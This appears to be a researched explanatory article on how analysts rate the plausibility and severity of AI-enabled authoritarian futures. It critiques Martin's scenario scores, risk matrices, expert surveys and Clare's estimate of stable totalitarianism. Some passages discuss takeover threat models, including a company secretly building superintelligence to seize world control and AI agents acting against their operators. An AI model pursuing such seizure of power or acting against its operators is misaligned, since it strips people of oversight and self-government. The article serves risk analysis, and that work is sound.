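# How plausible are AI-driven authoritarian futures? Rating scenarios and judging extrapolation from current trends

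## What does it mean to call a political future plausible or severe?

AI-driven authoritarian futures are possible future societies in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps a government, a company or a small group rule without effective opposition. Researchers on AI risk describe how such societies might arise, and many also judge how credible each account is and how bad the result would be. They express these judgements chiefly with the words "plausible" and "severe", which different writers use in different senses.

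Samuel Martin gives one such account in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (2024), a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. In his scenario, Western democracies form a successor to NATO in 2035 to guard against dangerous AI. Small cells and lone individuals then carry out mass terror attacks with biological, cyber and autonomous weapons, and the member states adopt a "necessary temporary surveillance state". The attacks continue, and frightened publics accept more monitoring. Persuasion software built to counter foreign propaganda starts to distort the reasoning of the alliance's own leaders, and the governments never end the surveillance.

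### Scenario, forecast, plausibility, probability

Martin's story is a scenario, meaning a described course of events that leads to a possible future. A forecast states what someone expects to happen, usually by a date and often with a probability, such as a 5% chance that some NATO member will have no legal limit on domestic surveillance by 2045. A scenario doesn't need a probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which relies heavily on scenarios in its assessments, defines one as a "plausible description" of how the future may develop, based on "a coherent and internally consistent set ..." (quoted in Jewell and Cherp 2023, *The feasibility of climate action*). Every scenario is plausible under that definition, so calling one plausible gives no reason to expect it.

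Jewell and Cherp distinguish "plausible", "feasible" and "probable" with the example of Anna, who might cross a lake. It is plausible that Anna crosses if she gets a boat and learns to sail. It is feasible if she has a boat and is learning to sail. She will probably cross soon if she has a boat she can sail and needs something on the other shore. "Possible" is broader than all three terms, since some writers use it for futures that depend on knowledge nobody has yet.

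We can call it plausible that Anna will go by assuming she decides to, but to call it probable we have to predict her decision. This difference is important for politics. Someone can call the surveillance story plausible by assuming that parliaments keep renewing the emergency law, but to call it probable they have to explain why parliaments would do so election after election, when opposition parties and courts have reasons to object.

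Few writers keep to these distinctions. Jewell and Cherp found published meanings of plausibility that range from something close to probability to something close to feasibility. *Understanding "plausibility"* (2019) also reports no consensus on the term, even though the field presents plausibility as a necessary test of a scenario. In *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, Wiek and colleagues (2013) tried to make the test less dependent on intuition. They consider a scenario sufficiently plausible when enough evidence supports it to call it "occurrable". They assess this with a set of indications, illustrated with scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. This requires more than internal consistency, but it is still a threshold, so two scenarios can both meet it even if one is fifty times more likely than the other.

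### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

Scenario planners have argued for decades over whether to attach probabilities to their scenarios. Herman Kahn wrote the first planning scenarios in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute. They traced alternative paths to nuclear war, and Kahn presented them as hypothetical, without probabilities. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) describes how practice split when companies took up the method. Ian Wilson's team at General Electric attached intuitive probabilities to four scenarios for the American consumer market, while Pierre Wack's team at Royal Dutch Shell attached none to its two scenarios for oil because Wack wanted to wean managers off statistical forecasts. Wack's approach prevailed, and Wilson eventually adopted it.

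The best case against assigning probabilities to scenarios is that probabilities over rival outcomes have to add up to one, which presupposes a complete list of outcomes, and nobody has a complete list of the political futures open to Europe in 2045. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, finds an alternative in the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who proposed asking how surprised a person would be if an outcome occurred. Several incompatible futures can all be unsurprising, so the surprise scores do not have to add up to a fixed total. Practitioners in the Shell tradition add that managers fix on the scenario with the highest probability, although the least likely one may be the most threatening, and that teams can usually agree on which stories are plausible but rarely on how probable they are.

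Millett replies that people rank scenarios anyway. In more than 100 projects, Millett saw teams and executives come to favour the scenarios they found most interesting, which tended to reflect company culture and wishful thinking. Stating a probability lets colleagues challenge that judgement and lets the person who made it revise it. These probabilities are Bayesian, meaning that they are degrees of belief that start from judgement and change with evidence, rather than frequencies calculated from past data. Millett spent a career working with software that generates such probabilities and so has a stake in their use, but recommends them only to organisations with the time and inclination to use them. The point about hidden rankings is still a good one. Even the Shell tradition's advice to treat all scenarios as equally likely is a probability judgement, and a strange one, since the scenarios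 were chosen for their variety.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, ran into the same difficulty when it built a set of AI scenarios. Its team considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it, so that policymakers would think about each path and the decisions leading to it. But the team had narrowed the 512 possible combinations of nine yes-or-no parameters to roughly ten groups by discarding those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it rejected as unrealistic an AI arms race between the United States and China in a world where AI cannot automate AI research, which amounts to assigning that combination a likelihood near zero. The team conceded that such judgements vary from person to person. It also dropped one combination that it did not think unlikely, because a version with large-scale misuse was more useful for policy. Whether a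 published set includes a scenario is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone expects it.

Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, argue that treating plausibility and probability as alternatives has produced rival schools, and that the two ideas should be combined in richer ways. They offer this tentatively, but it seems sensible for political futures, provided that raters say which sense they mean. An official who wants a parliament to rehearse its response to several emergencies can work from coherent stories without numbers. But a funder choosing between work on surveillance law and work on defences against bioweapons is comparing likelihoods, even if the scale is labelled "plausibility", so the rules of probability apply.

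### Severity and kinds of rule

Severity is how bad the outcome would be if the scenario happened. Martin measures it more narrowly, as the chance that the scenario would then cause an existential catastrophe. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Human extinction is the standard case, but Ord also counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship.

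This measure gives results that an ordinary reader may find jarring. A dictatorship that imprisons millions of people and falls after forty years could score close to zero, because humanity recovers. How long a regime lasts matters at least as much as how cruel it is, which is why writers on the subject distinguish several kinds of rule:

- **Authoritarian rule** is government in which opposition, courts and elections cannot effectively check those in power.
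- **Totalitarian rule** is an extreme form of authoritarian rule that seeks to control the whole of social and private life.
- **Stable totalitarianism** is totalitarian rule that lasts for many centuries or indefinitely.

In the surveillance story, police who read everyone's messages under a law that the next parliament could repeal have seriously damaged liberty, but the country is not yet authoritarian. It becomes authoritarian if the police use the messages to jail opposition candidates and no court can stop them. It becomes totalitarian if the state also polices friendships, beliefs and private talk. How long such a regime could last is a separate question. Nazi Germany was totalitarian and lasted twelve years, and evidence that surveillance laws tend to persist does little to show whether a totalitarian regime could last for centuries.

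### Centralisation and securitisation

People who think the surveillance story credible usually point to existing trends, two of which have technical names. One is centralisation, the movement of power or resources into fewer hands. It can happen in government, as when a cabinet takes over decisions that parliament used to make, or in an industry. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* sorts its scenarios partly by whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI, and warns that power may gather around model developers, chip suppliers and data centre owners. Either political or industrial centralisation can happen without the other. For example, a prime minister might acquire sweeping emergency powers in a country that buys its AI from a dozen rival firms.

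Securitisation means treating an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. The standard account is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde of the Copenhagen School. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, they sort issues by how governments and the public treat them. Most political actors and the public take no interest in a non-political issue. A political issue requires government decisions, made under the usual rules and with open debate. A securitised issue is handled outside those rules because people have accepted that it threatens the survival of something they value, often the state or the nation.

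An issue becomes a security issue through what philosophers of language call a speech act, an utterance that changes the world as well as describing it, such as "I do" at a wedding. Someone with authority declares an existential threat and asks for emergency measures, which Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde call a securitising move. It counts as securitisation only once the relevant audience accepts it. The size of the danger does not determine whether this happens. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, yet governments used terrorism to justify large-scale surveillance after September 2001.

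An audience's acceptance is hard to observe. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, note that the original theory barely defines the audience, and that there are often several. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair lacked the British public's moral support but won Parliament's formal agreement, which was enough for him to act. Some scholars also reject the sharp line between normal and exceptional politics and study the everyday practices of security agencies instead. Anyone who cites a "trend towards securitisation" should therefore say what is growing, since speeches about threats, votes for emergency powers and routine monitoring can each rise while the others fall.

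Calling an issue securitised also doesn't settle whether the threat is real. Some critics of the Copenhagen School want governments to securitise climate change because they think the danger warrants it. A securitised issue can also return to ordinary politics, which is called desecuritisation. The surveillance story requires that an issue be successfully securitised and then not desecuritised.

### Conditional ratings

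Many ratings depend on assumptions about the future world. Bales points out that someone building a threat model, a systematic assessment of how AI might lead to catastrophe, can either assess claims about the future or take them as given, which makes the result conditional on them. Bales's own model assumes, among other things, that no single actor comes to dominate the world and that change stays slow enough for people to follow. Martin's likelihood scores also assume a baseline world, some ten to twenty years ahead. Nordmann, in *(Im)Plausibility2*, calls such judgements "plausibility squared", since the rater asks what is plausible in an imagined world that is itself only a more or less plausible successor to the present one.

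To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 20% chance that by 2045 AI enables small groups to carry out mass-casualty attacks. Suppose also that, if it does, a particular democracy has a 30% chance of making its temporary surveillance permanent. The probability of both happening is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If permanent surveillance has a 1% chance without the attacks, that adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, for a total of 6.8%. A reader who takes the 30% for the overall risk overstates it more than fourfold. A second analyst who accepted both conditional figures but put the chance of the attacks at 70% would arrive at 21.3%, about three times the first estimate.

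### Strong and weak variants

Scenarios often come in a strong and a weak variant, where the strong one includes everything in the weak one and adds more. Let W stand for "emergency surveillance outlasts the emergency". Let S stand for "emergency surveillance outlasts the emergency, and courts and elections can no longer check the government". Every future that contains S also contains W, so

P(W) = P(S) + P(W without S).

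The last term cannot be negative, so P(W) is at least as large as P(S). This result, the entailment rule, follows from logic alone and does not determine the size of the gap. If permanent surveillance always led to unchecked government, the two probabilities would be equal.

The rule no longer applies when "weak" means *only* the weak outcome, that is, permanent surveillance in a country where courts and elections still bind the government. This outcome is W without S, so it and S cannot both happen. If P(W) is 30% and P(S) is 4%, the weak-only outcome has a probability of 26% and is much more likely than S. If P(S) is 20% instead, the weak-only outcome has a probability of 10%, and S is twice as likely. S becomes the more likely of the two once the probability of S given W exceeds one half.

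Martin's remark that weak forms of the surveillance story are "much more plausible" can therefore be read in two ways. If the weak forms include the strong one, they must be at least as probable, and only the word "much" needs evidence. If they exclude it, the whole remark needs evidence, because it claims that a democracy which starts moving toward the strong form usually stops before reaching it.

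The rule also applies only when both variants share the same background assumptions. A rater can consistently give S 30% assuming mass-casualty attacks occur and W 10% overall. The ratings must also be probabilities. A rater who scores how coherent a story is may reasonably put S above W, because the extra steps supply motives and causes that the shorter version lacks. Finally, the strong variant must contain the weak one. A general who abolishes parliament before anyone has passed an emergency law reaches unchecked rule without going through W, so the rule doesn't imply that expanded police powers are likelier than that coup.

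## How have AI-driven authoritarian scenarios been scored?

Martin scored thirteen scenarios in an October 2024 report. Five, including the surveillance story, are about totalitarian rule. The other eight are about war and what Martin calls decay, a weakening of society that leaves it more exposed to other disasters. Martin prints the reasons beside each score, so readers can check whether the reasons support the number.

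### The survey behind the report

The report grew out of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, for which Clarke and colleagues sent questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, 75 of whom replied. (Martin dates the survey to 2019, but it ran in August 2020.) Respondents had to suppose that AI had already led to an existential catastrophe and say how likely each of five scenarios was to have caused it. In three, AI systems seized control or pursued aims that people did not share. The fourth was a war made worse by AI, and the fifth was deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war. A sixth option covered anything else.

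The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "other". Respondents disagreed widely, even though the medians were similar. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6. One of the surveyors later acknowledged that the scenarios were not clearly mutually exclusive and told readers to treat the results only as "signposts".

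None of the named scenarios was specifically about dictatorship. Martin built the totalitarian category from answers respondents wrote under "other" in which AI makes the world too stable rather than too unstable. The survey therefore gave Martin a reason to look at totalitarianism, but no estimate of how likely it is.

The survey's percentages also measure something different from Martin's scores. Clarke and colleagues asked how probable a scenario is given that a catastrophe has happened. Martin asks how likely the scenario is, and then how likely a catastrophe is given the scenario. Bayes' theorem connects these quantities:

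P(scenario given catastrophe) = P(scenario) × P(catastrophe given scenario) ÷ P(catastrophe).

An unlikely scenario can therefore score highly in the survey if it nearly always ends in catastrophe. Suppose one scenario has a 1% chance of happening and a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, while another has a 20% chance of happening and a 2% chance of causing one if it does. The first contributes 0.9 percentage points to the total risk and the second 0.4, so the first should get more than twice the second's share in the survey.

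### The baseline world and the two scales

In Martin's baseline world, set ten to twenty years ahead, AI is used in almost every kind of work. Factories in rich countries run with almost no people, and many white-collar jobs have disappeared. Untrained viewers can't tell generated video from real footage. Regulation is haphazard, the leading military powers own vast numbers of autonomous weapons, and most people expect superintelligent AI within the decade.

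Martin also assumes that AI advances over years rather than weeks, so that human organisations using it remain the main actors. He further assumes that AI systems are obedient or passive enough for misuse to be a bigger worry than the systems' own behaviour.

Each scenario then gets two scores from 1 to 10. The first is for how likely the scenario is in the baseline world, which Martin calls "likelihood" when explaining the method and "plausibility" in the results. The second is for severity, where a 10 means that an existential catastrophe would be certain. Martin defines no other point on either scale, and says that the scores rest on "initial intuition and judgement" and are meant to pick out scenarios that deserve more research.

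### The five totalitarian scenarios

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks*, a report summary, lists three mechanisms behind these scenarios: better surveillance, stronger persuasion tools, and an automated economy that rewards centralisation. The scenarios differ mainly in who benefits.

| Scenario | What happens | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2084 | China wins the AI race, turns totalitarian and conquers the world | 2: needs many assumptions about weapons, automation and Chinese politics to hold together | 6: could destroy much human potential, but it is unclear how total the rule would be |
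| Silent Strings | A coalition allied with the Chinese Communist Party spreads a totalitarian ideology through trade, propaganda and exported surveillance systems | 3: needs a coordinated effort by a group that does not yet exist | 5: an ideology that spreads by consent may be less harsh |
| Freedom in Security | Western democracies under terrorist attack slide into a permanent surveillance state | 3: needs an extreme extrapolation of trends | 4: the original motive is limited and benign, but nothing outside checks the regime |
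| Let Them Eat Cake | AI takes most jobs, and a rich elite no longer needs anyone else's work or consent | 6: continues business as usual, if society responds weakly | 4: wastes human potential, but the elite has no ideological motive for repression |
| Authoritarian Pivotal Act | A company secretly builds an obedient superintelligence and takes over the world before a rival can | 3: could happen if AI improves very fast and stays under control, but a company would have to be willing | 4: the result resembles Freedom in Security |

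Martin gives most of the scenarios low plausibility scores because totalitarian states are historically rare, and stories of totalitarian takeover usually require such states to gain an extreme advantage from AI. Martin looked for good evidence of that advantage and did not find it.

For the scenario in *2084* to happen, China would have to be confident of winning a nuclear war, which Martin thinks would take a military lead equivalent to a century or more of progress. *Silent Strings* requires no such conquest, but its organisers would have to hold many governments and private groups together for years and impose one ideology on very different cultures. They would also depend heavily on AI persuasion, and Martin considers its power speculative.

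### Freedom in Security, step by step

The surveillance story is the only one of the five in which established democracies do most of the damage to themselves while trying to protect the public. In full, it runs as follows:

1. After several near misses with rogue AI and with people misusing AI, Western countries found the PLATO Alliance in 2035 as a successor to NATO. (The letters stand for Peace, Liberty, and Technological Oversight.)
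2. AI safety becomes a mainstream political issue. Sensational news coverage, pressure from technology companies and heavy-handed government intervention make the alliance's politics unstable, and fear starts to drive policy.
3. The mass terror attacks begin, as faster AI-driven innovation puts powerful weapons within reach of small cells and lone individuals.
4. The alliance adopts surveillance as a temporary measure. Police can't find a lone attacker in advance without watching more or less everyone.
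5. The attacks get worse. Elected governments rely more on surveillance and cut back personal freedoms, and much of the public agrees that this is safer.
6. The alliance begins to use its counter-propaganda software internally, which distorts its leaders' reasoning and leads to irrational, oppressive policies.
7. The surveillance becomes permanent. In practice the member states now differ little from authoritarian ones, and malicious people can exploit the system.

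Martin finds some support for this in history. Democracies have cut back freedoms in past crises, and the United States greatly expanded its security agencies after September 2001. Privacy is also a fairly recent norm, and people who say they dislike surveillance often put up with it. The story also requires only that the countries now leading in AI stay ahead, whereas 2084 needs China to overtake them. For this reason, Martin considers the story "a bit more likely" than 2084.

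However, dangerous weapons may continue to require money and expertise, and defenders will have AI too. Interest groups, courts and public opinion make it hard to dismantle democratic institutions. Martin expects moderate policy changes if the weapons stay expensive and hard to get. Even if they don't, the scenario depends on leaders who keep believing that total surveillance is necessary, or who disregard its downsides. It scores 3 because it requires "an extreme extrapolation of trends towards centralization and securitization".

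That phrase fits steps 4 and 5, which extend the familiar pattern of governments responding to attacks with more surveillance. But the mass attacks in step 3 depend on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and step 6 depends on software that can corrupt the judgement of the people who commissioned it. Neither condition would follow from centralisation or securitisation, however far those trends went. Studying bioweapons and persuasion would do more to improve on Martin's score of 3 than measuring the two trends more accurately.

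### Are the scores probabilities?

The obvious way to read a likelihood score of 3 out of 10 is as a 30% chance. Read this way, the five plausibility scores add up to 170%. A total above 100% isn't in itself a contradiction, because the scenarios aren't all mutually exclusive. For example, mass unemployment and a surveillance state could easily occur in the same country.

2084, Silent Strings and Authoritarian Pivotal Act each end with one regime ruling the world. If we treat them as mutually exclusive, their scores imply an 80% chance of global authoritarian rule in the baseline world. Martin clearly doesn't believe this, since the report rates the whole totalitarian category as having low plausibility.

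The decay scenarios provide more direct evidence against reading the scores as percentages. Misaligned Metrics, in which companies rush unreliable AI into everyday use, scores 7 for plausibility. Yet Martin warns that continuing existing trends does not make it more than 50% likely, citing sleepwalk bias (the tendency to assume that people will not respond to a danger they can see coming). Since a scenario that scores 7 may be less than 50% likely, the score does not mean a 70% probability. The percentage reading also leaves out small probabilities. If each point were worth ten percentage points, the lowest possible score would mean 10%, which is far too high for a one-in-a-thousand scenario.

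It seems best to treat the plausibility scores as a rough ranking. Even then, there are problems with comparing them.

Martin calls the totalitarian category implausible, although it includes Let Them Eat Cake, which scores 6 for plausibility. This breaks the entailment rule, which says a category must be at least as plausible as any scenario in it. The "low" rating probably applies to totalitarian takeover, which Let Them Eat Cake doesn't include. It describes extreme inequality and a retreat from democracy, which could develop into totalitarian rule but need not. Leaving it out would make the category more consistent, with no plausibility score above 3.

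The 6 for Let Them Eat Cake and the 3 for Freedom in Security are based on different assumptions about how society would respond. Let Them Eat Cake is scored on the assumption that society responds weakly to mass unemployment. Martin concedes that elected governments would need to be almost powerless, or captured by special interests to an unprecedented degree, since even modest redistribution in a much richer economy would prevent the poverty. Freedom in Security scores low partly because courts and voters might push back. The 6 would therefore have to be lowered to allow for the chance of a stronger response before it could be compared with the 3.

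Authoritarian Pivotal Act has a similar problem. It depends on AI improving very suddenly, but in Martin's baseline, progress takes years. It's unclear whether the score of 3 applies to the whole scenario or only to what a company would do after the sudden improvement.

The plausibility score for Freedom in Security is for the extreme form of the scenario. Martin says that some growth in surveillance seems plausible but that "true totalitarianism faces substantial friction". The severity score should therefore measure how bad the extreme form would be if it happened, but much of the severity discussion is about milder restrictions, such as wider police powers and limits on security-related speech, which leave democracy and dissent in place. Martin adds that full totalitarianism would be an existential catastrophe, but that reaching it "seems doubtful given opposing interests and institutional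 inertia".

This counts the same doubt twice. To see how much that can matter, suppose that permanent surveillance of some kind has a 30% chance, that one case in ten becomes totalitarian, and that 40% of those totalitarian cases end in existential catastrophe, while the milder cases never do. There are two correct ways to calculate the risk:

- For the extreme form alone, the probability is 3% and the severity is 40%, which gives 1.2%.
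- For all forms together, the probability is 30% and the average severity is 4%, which also gives 1.2%.

Taking the probability from the first line and the severity from the second gives 0.12%, ten times too low. We can't say Martin's scores are wrong by this factor, since they come from intuition rather than calculation. But the stated reasons mix the two lines, so the severity of the extreme form should probably be higher than 4.

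A gap in Martin's argument is also a reason to move the score the other way. Martin says totalitarianism would be an existential catastrophe because it would end political and social pluralism, but the report's own definition also requires the loss to be irreversible. Martin doesn't explain why the alliance's surveillance state would last indefinitely, or what would happen in countries outside it.

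### What happens when the scores are multiplied?

Analysts often estimate a risk by multiplying its probability by its severity. Martin does not do this, and instead gives priority to scenarios that score high on both scales. A reader might still want a single number for each scenario, and the products are easy to calculate:

- Let Them Eat Cake: 6 × 4 = 24
- Silent Strings: 3 × 5 = 15
- 2084: 2 × 6 = 12
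- Freedom in Security: 3 × 4 = 12
- Authoritarian Pivotal Act: 3 × 4 = 12

These products have little meaning because the scores are ordinal. They rank scenarios without showing how far apart they are, so a 6 is higher than a 3 but not necessarily twice as high. Suppose plausibility scores of 2 and 3 stand for probabilities of 2% and 3%, and severity scores of 5 and 6 stand for 10% and 30%. These values keep Martin's order on both scales, but Silent Strings then has a risk of 0.3% and 2084 has a risk of 0.6%, which reverses their order in the list.

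Some scenarios can still be ranked without relying on the distances. One scenario ranks above another if it scores higher on one scale and at least as high on the other. The five totalitarian scenarios form ten pairs, and this rule ranks four of them. Let Them Eat Cake and Silent Strings each rank above both Freedom in Security and Authoritarian Pivotal Act, and those last two tie. The other five pairs, including every pair that contains 2084, can't be ranked this way.

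Martin's main conclusion, that war is the biggest threat, does better by this test. The report's two war scenarios score 4 and 9 (The 60 Second War, between the United States and China) and 5 and 7 (Catalytic Conflict, between NATO and Russia). Both beat four of the five totalitarian scenarios on both scales. The exception is Let Them Eat Cake, which scores higher for plausibility, at 6. Anyone who accepts Martin's orderings should therefore rank war above the other four, without needing to multiply the scores.

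Sorting by two scores in this way resembles using a risk matrix, a table that assigns a priority to each combination of frequency and severity. These tables are common in engineering, health care and government. Cox (2008) analyzed them mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. It can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, a fault called range compression.

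A risk matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating, but the ten-pound spill would rate higher on severity and so get higher priority. Yet the one-ounce leak releases 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

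The most serious fault appears when severe hazards are also the rare ones. Cox shows this with a matrix that rates severity and frequency as either low or high. A hazard that is low on both gets low priority, and one that is high on only one gets medium priority. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, "high" starts at 0.5, and frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with severity 0.4 then has frequency 0.35 and a risk of 0.14, but gets low priority. A hazard with severity 0.7 has frequency 0.05 and a risk of only 0.035, but gets medium priority. Using this matrix to set priorities would be worse than choosing at random.

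Martin's five totalitarian scenarios also tend to score lower on plausibility the more severe they are. The least plausible is the most severe, and the most plausible is among the least severe. The rank correlation between plausibility and severity is −0.75 for these five scenarios and about −0.4 for all thirteen, though both samples are small. We might expect this pattern in political scenarios generally, since a more extreme outcome usually requires more things to go wrong.

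In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested Cox's warning on twelve infection risks from blood transfusions. They chose this example because frequency data existed and more severe infections tended to be rarer (the rank correlation was −0.81). The matrix sorted the twelve real risks into broadly correct groups, though its "low" group included risks that differed by a factor of a thousand. They produced a reversal only by adding invented cases that fitted the pattern in the data. They concluded that the fault is real but limited in practice, and that organisations should keep using matrices to start a discussion but not to make the decision.

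This is a fair defence of matrices in public health, but less of it applies to political scenarios. Vatanpour and colleagues could check the matrix because they had measured frequencies and their categories had stated boundaries, each ten times the one before. No such frequency exists for a global surveillance state. Martin could still have given critics a definite claim to dispute by defining the scale's points, for example by saying that a 2 means about 1% and a 3 about 3%.

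### Other surveys of plausibility and impact

Researchers have not settled on a better method since. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that scenarios have become more sophisticated, but methods for assigning them probabilities or comparing their importance remain limited. Two surveys have collected ratings from more people.

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) asked experts in the public and private sectors to rate parts of possible futures instead of whole scenarios in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence*. A version of their questionnaire, *AI Alternative Futures*, has fourteen dimensions, such as how fast AI improves, who develops it and how well international governance works. Each dimension has three or four conditions, 46 in all. Respondents rate how likely each condition is, from "highly likely" to "highly unlikely", and then how it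 would affect society, technical safety and security.

Choosing one condition from each dimension gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ combinations, or about 15 million, far too many to write up as stories. The ratings help researchers decide which ones to examine. Experts were more uncertain about a scenario with a powerful AI agent, confident about futures with multiple agents, and more concerned about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals or seek influence.

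Rating conditions separately is useful here because an expert can call one likely, such as AI monopolies centralising control, without endorsing a story about the end of elections. But none of the 46 conditions is a form of government, so the survey produces no score for authoritarian rule. The separate ratings also don't show how likely the conditions are to occur together. The questionnaire refers respondents to a standard risk matrix as an example, so Cox's objections apply here too.

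*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey that addresses the question more directly. It was a Delphi study of 272 experts, run in three rounds in late 2025, in which participants answered anonymously, saw one another's reasons and could revise their answers. For each of 24 risks, they divided their probability for the period to 2030 among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. This avoids the confusion between strong and weak forms in Martin's report, because mild and extreme outcomes are rated separately and the probabilities add up to 100%.

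The experts gave "power centralization" an 18% chance (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) of causing catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies carried on as they were. The estimate fell to 11% if they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Both figures look alarming beside Martin's verdict that totalitarianism is implausible, especially over such a short period.

The experts' estimates don't all measure the same thing. The definition of the risk includes growing inequality and an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, as well as concentrated power. Harm counts as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of global democratic collapse or "authoritarian lock-in". An expert who expects a monopoly to cost consumers $150 billion and one who expects a permanent dictatorship would therefore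 both put their probability in the top level. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in might belong with harms of more than 100 million deaths, a hundred times their threshold. They also note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

The 18% is therefore an estimate for a broad class of harms, and the share that involves authoritarian rule is unknown. Adding the 18% to the figures for other risks would repeat the mistake of summing Martin's scores to 170%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely at least one catastrophe was, and they expect the catastrophes to be correlated.

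### Which assumptions about AI have dated?

Much of Martin's evidence about AI systems is from 2023, and some of it is now outdated. The clearest example is the claim that general-purpose AI tools did not yet show "substantial agency". Leading companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, including software work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

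It's hard to say whether this should raise or lower the scores. A government with capable agents needs fewer officials to read messages and follow suspects, and so relies on fewer people who might refuse, which makes Freedom in Security easier to carry out. But agents that act against their operators' wishes could cause a catastrophe before any human regime became permanent, which would make all five totalitarian stories less likely.

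This second possibility bears on Martin's assumption that people would worry more about misuse than about the AI's own behaviour. That assumption now looks doubtful, though it has not clearly failed. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave AI misalignment (systems pursuing goals their operators did not intend) about a 17% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, almost the same as they gave power centralisation.

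The Let Them Eat Cake scenario needs a different revision. In Martin's version, general AI remains out of reach and large numbers of specialised tools take over jobs task by task. The industry has instead built general-purpose models that do many kinds of work. Either could cause mass unemployment, so the score of 6 might still be right, but part of Martin's justification for it, that AI would consist of specialised tools, no longer holds.

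The baseline's timing has also become less accurate. Martin described a world ten to twenty years ahead in which most people think superintelligence is at most a decade away. Many leading AI researchers already think so, while other features of the baseline, such as almost fully automated manufacturing, have not arrived. The timing matters for Freedom in Security because the alliance does not form until 2035. If AI capable of helping mass-casualty attackers arrives well before then, governments will have to respond through the institutions they have now, so a rating of the story should start from those institutions.

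## How do writers turn a chain of events into a probability?

Martin scored each scenario as a whole, by intuition. Other writers break a future into steps, estimate the chance of each step and multiply the results. They rely on the chain rule of probability, which for three events is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The multiplication rule is exact, so any error must come from the probabilities or the choice of steps. Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, and the world may look quite different from ours by then.

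### Clare's three steps

Stephen Clare applied the method to stable totalitarianism in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a 2024 article for a group that advises people on socially useful careers. Clare argues that totalitarian regimes have ended through foreign opposition, internal resistance or change after a leader's death, and that AI could weaken all three checks. It could give one state a large military lead, help police find dissidents before they organise, and keep enforcing a dictator's goals after the dictator has died. The calculation covers roughly the next century:

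- There is a 25% chance that new technologies, particularly AI, make it technically possible to entrench a regime.
- There is a 25% chance that a leader or group tries to use them for this.
- There is a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed.

The product is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.003125, or about 0.3%. Clare gives this as 1 in 330, although the unrounded figure is 1 in 320.

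Clare acknowledges how rough this estimate is and invites readers to try their own numbers. Doubling all three inputs gives 2.5% and halving them gives 0.04%, a 64-fold range. That range assumes that all three errors go in the same direction. If each input is separately either twice or half what it should be, the true figure is 0.16% or 0.63% in six of the eight possible combinations. The wide range is still safer to keep in mind, because someone who underestimates AI will probably set all three inputs too low.

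Clare mainly defends the 5% chance that an attempt succeeds, arguing that a would-be permanent dictator has to solve hard technical problems, defeat fierce resistance and head off every later social change that might end the regime. The 25% chance that anyone tries gets much less support, and some of Clare's own evidence suggests it is too low. V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy, classes about half the world's countries as autocracies. Clare also describes Chinese emperors who experimented with immortality elixirs, and Kim Il-Sung, who received transfusions of young Koreans' blood in the hope of living longer. If technology made permanent rule possible and fifty rulers each had an independent 3% chance of attempting it, the chance of at least one attempt would be 78%. Using 78% instead of 25% raises the total to about 1%. However, if we count every half-hearted attempt, a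 larger share will fail and the 5% may have to come down, so an analyst can't set the two inputs separately.

### A hundredfold revision

David Althaus, who has written about long-term risks from malevolent leaders, criticised the article soon after it appeared and quoted its estimate as about 1 in 30,000. Anyone who reads the article now will find 1 in 330. The discrepancy is not a misquotation, because another reader copied out the earlier calculation in full:

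- There was a 10% chance that someone, at some point, invents an AI system that gives its controller a decisive edge.
- There was a 3% chance that a totalitarian state invents it first, or that the first state to invent it becomes totalitarian.
- There was a 1% chance that this state entrenches its rule perpetually.

These multiply to 0.003%. 80,000 Hours says on the Effective Altruism Forum that it updated the article in response to feedback, but it doesn't say what it changed. The copied passage is good evidence that the calculation was among the changes, but there is no evidence of whose feedback prompted them.

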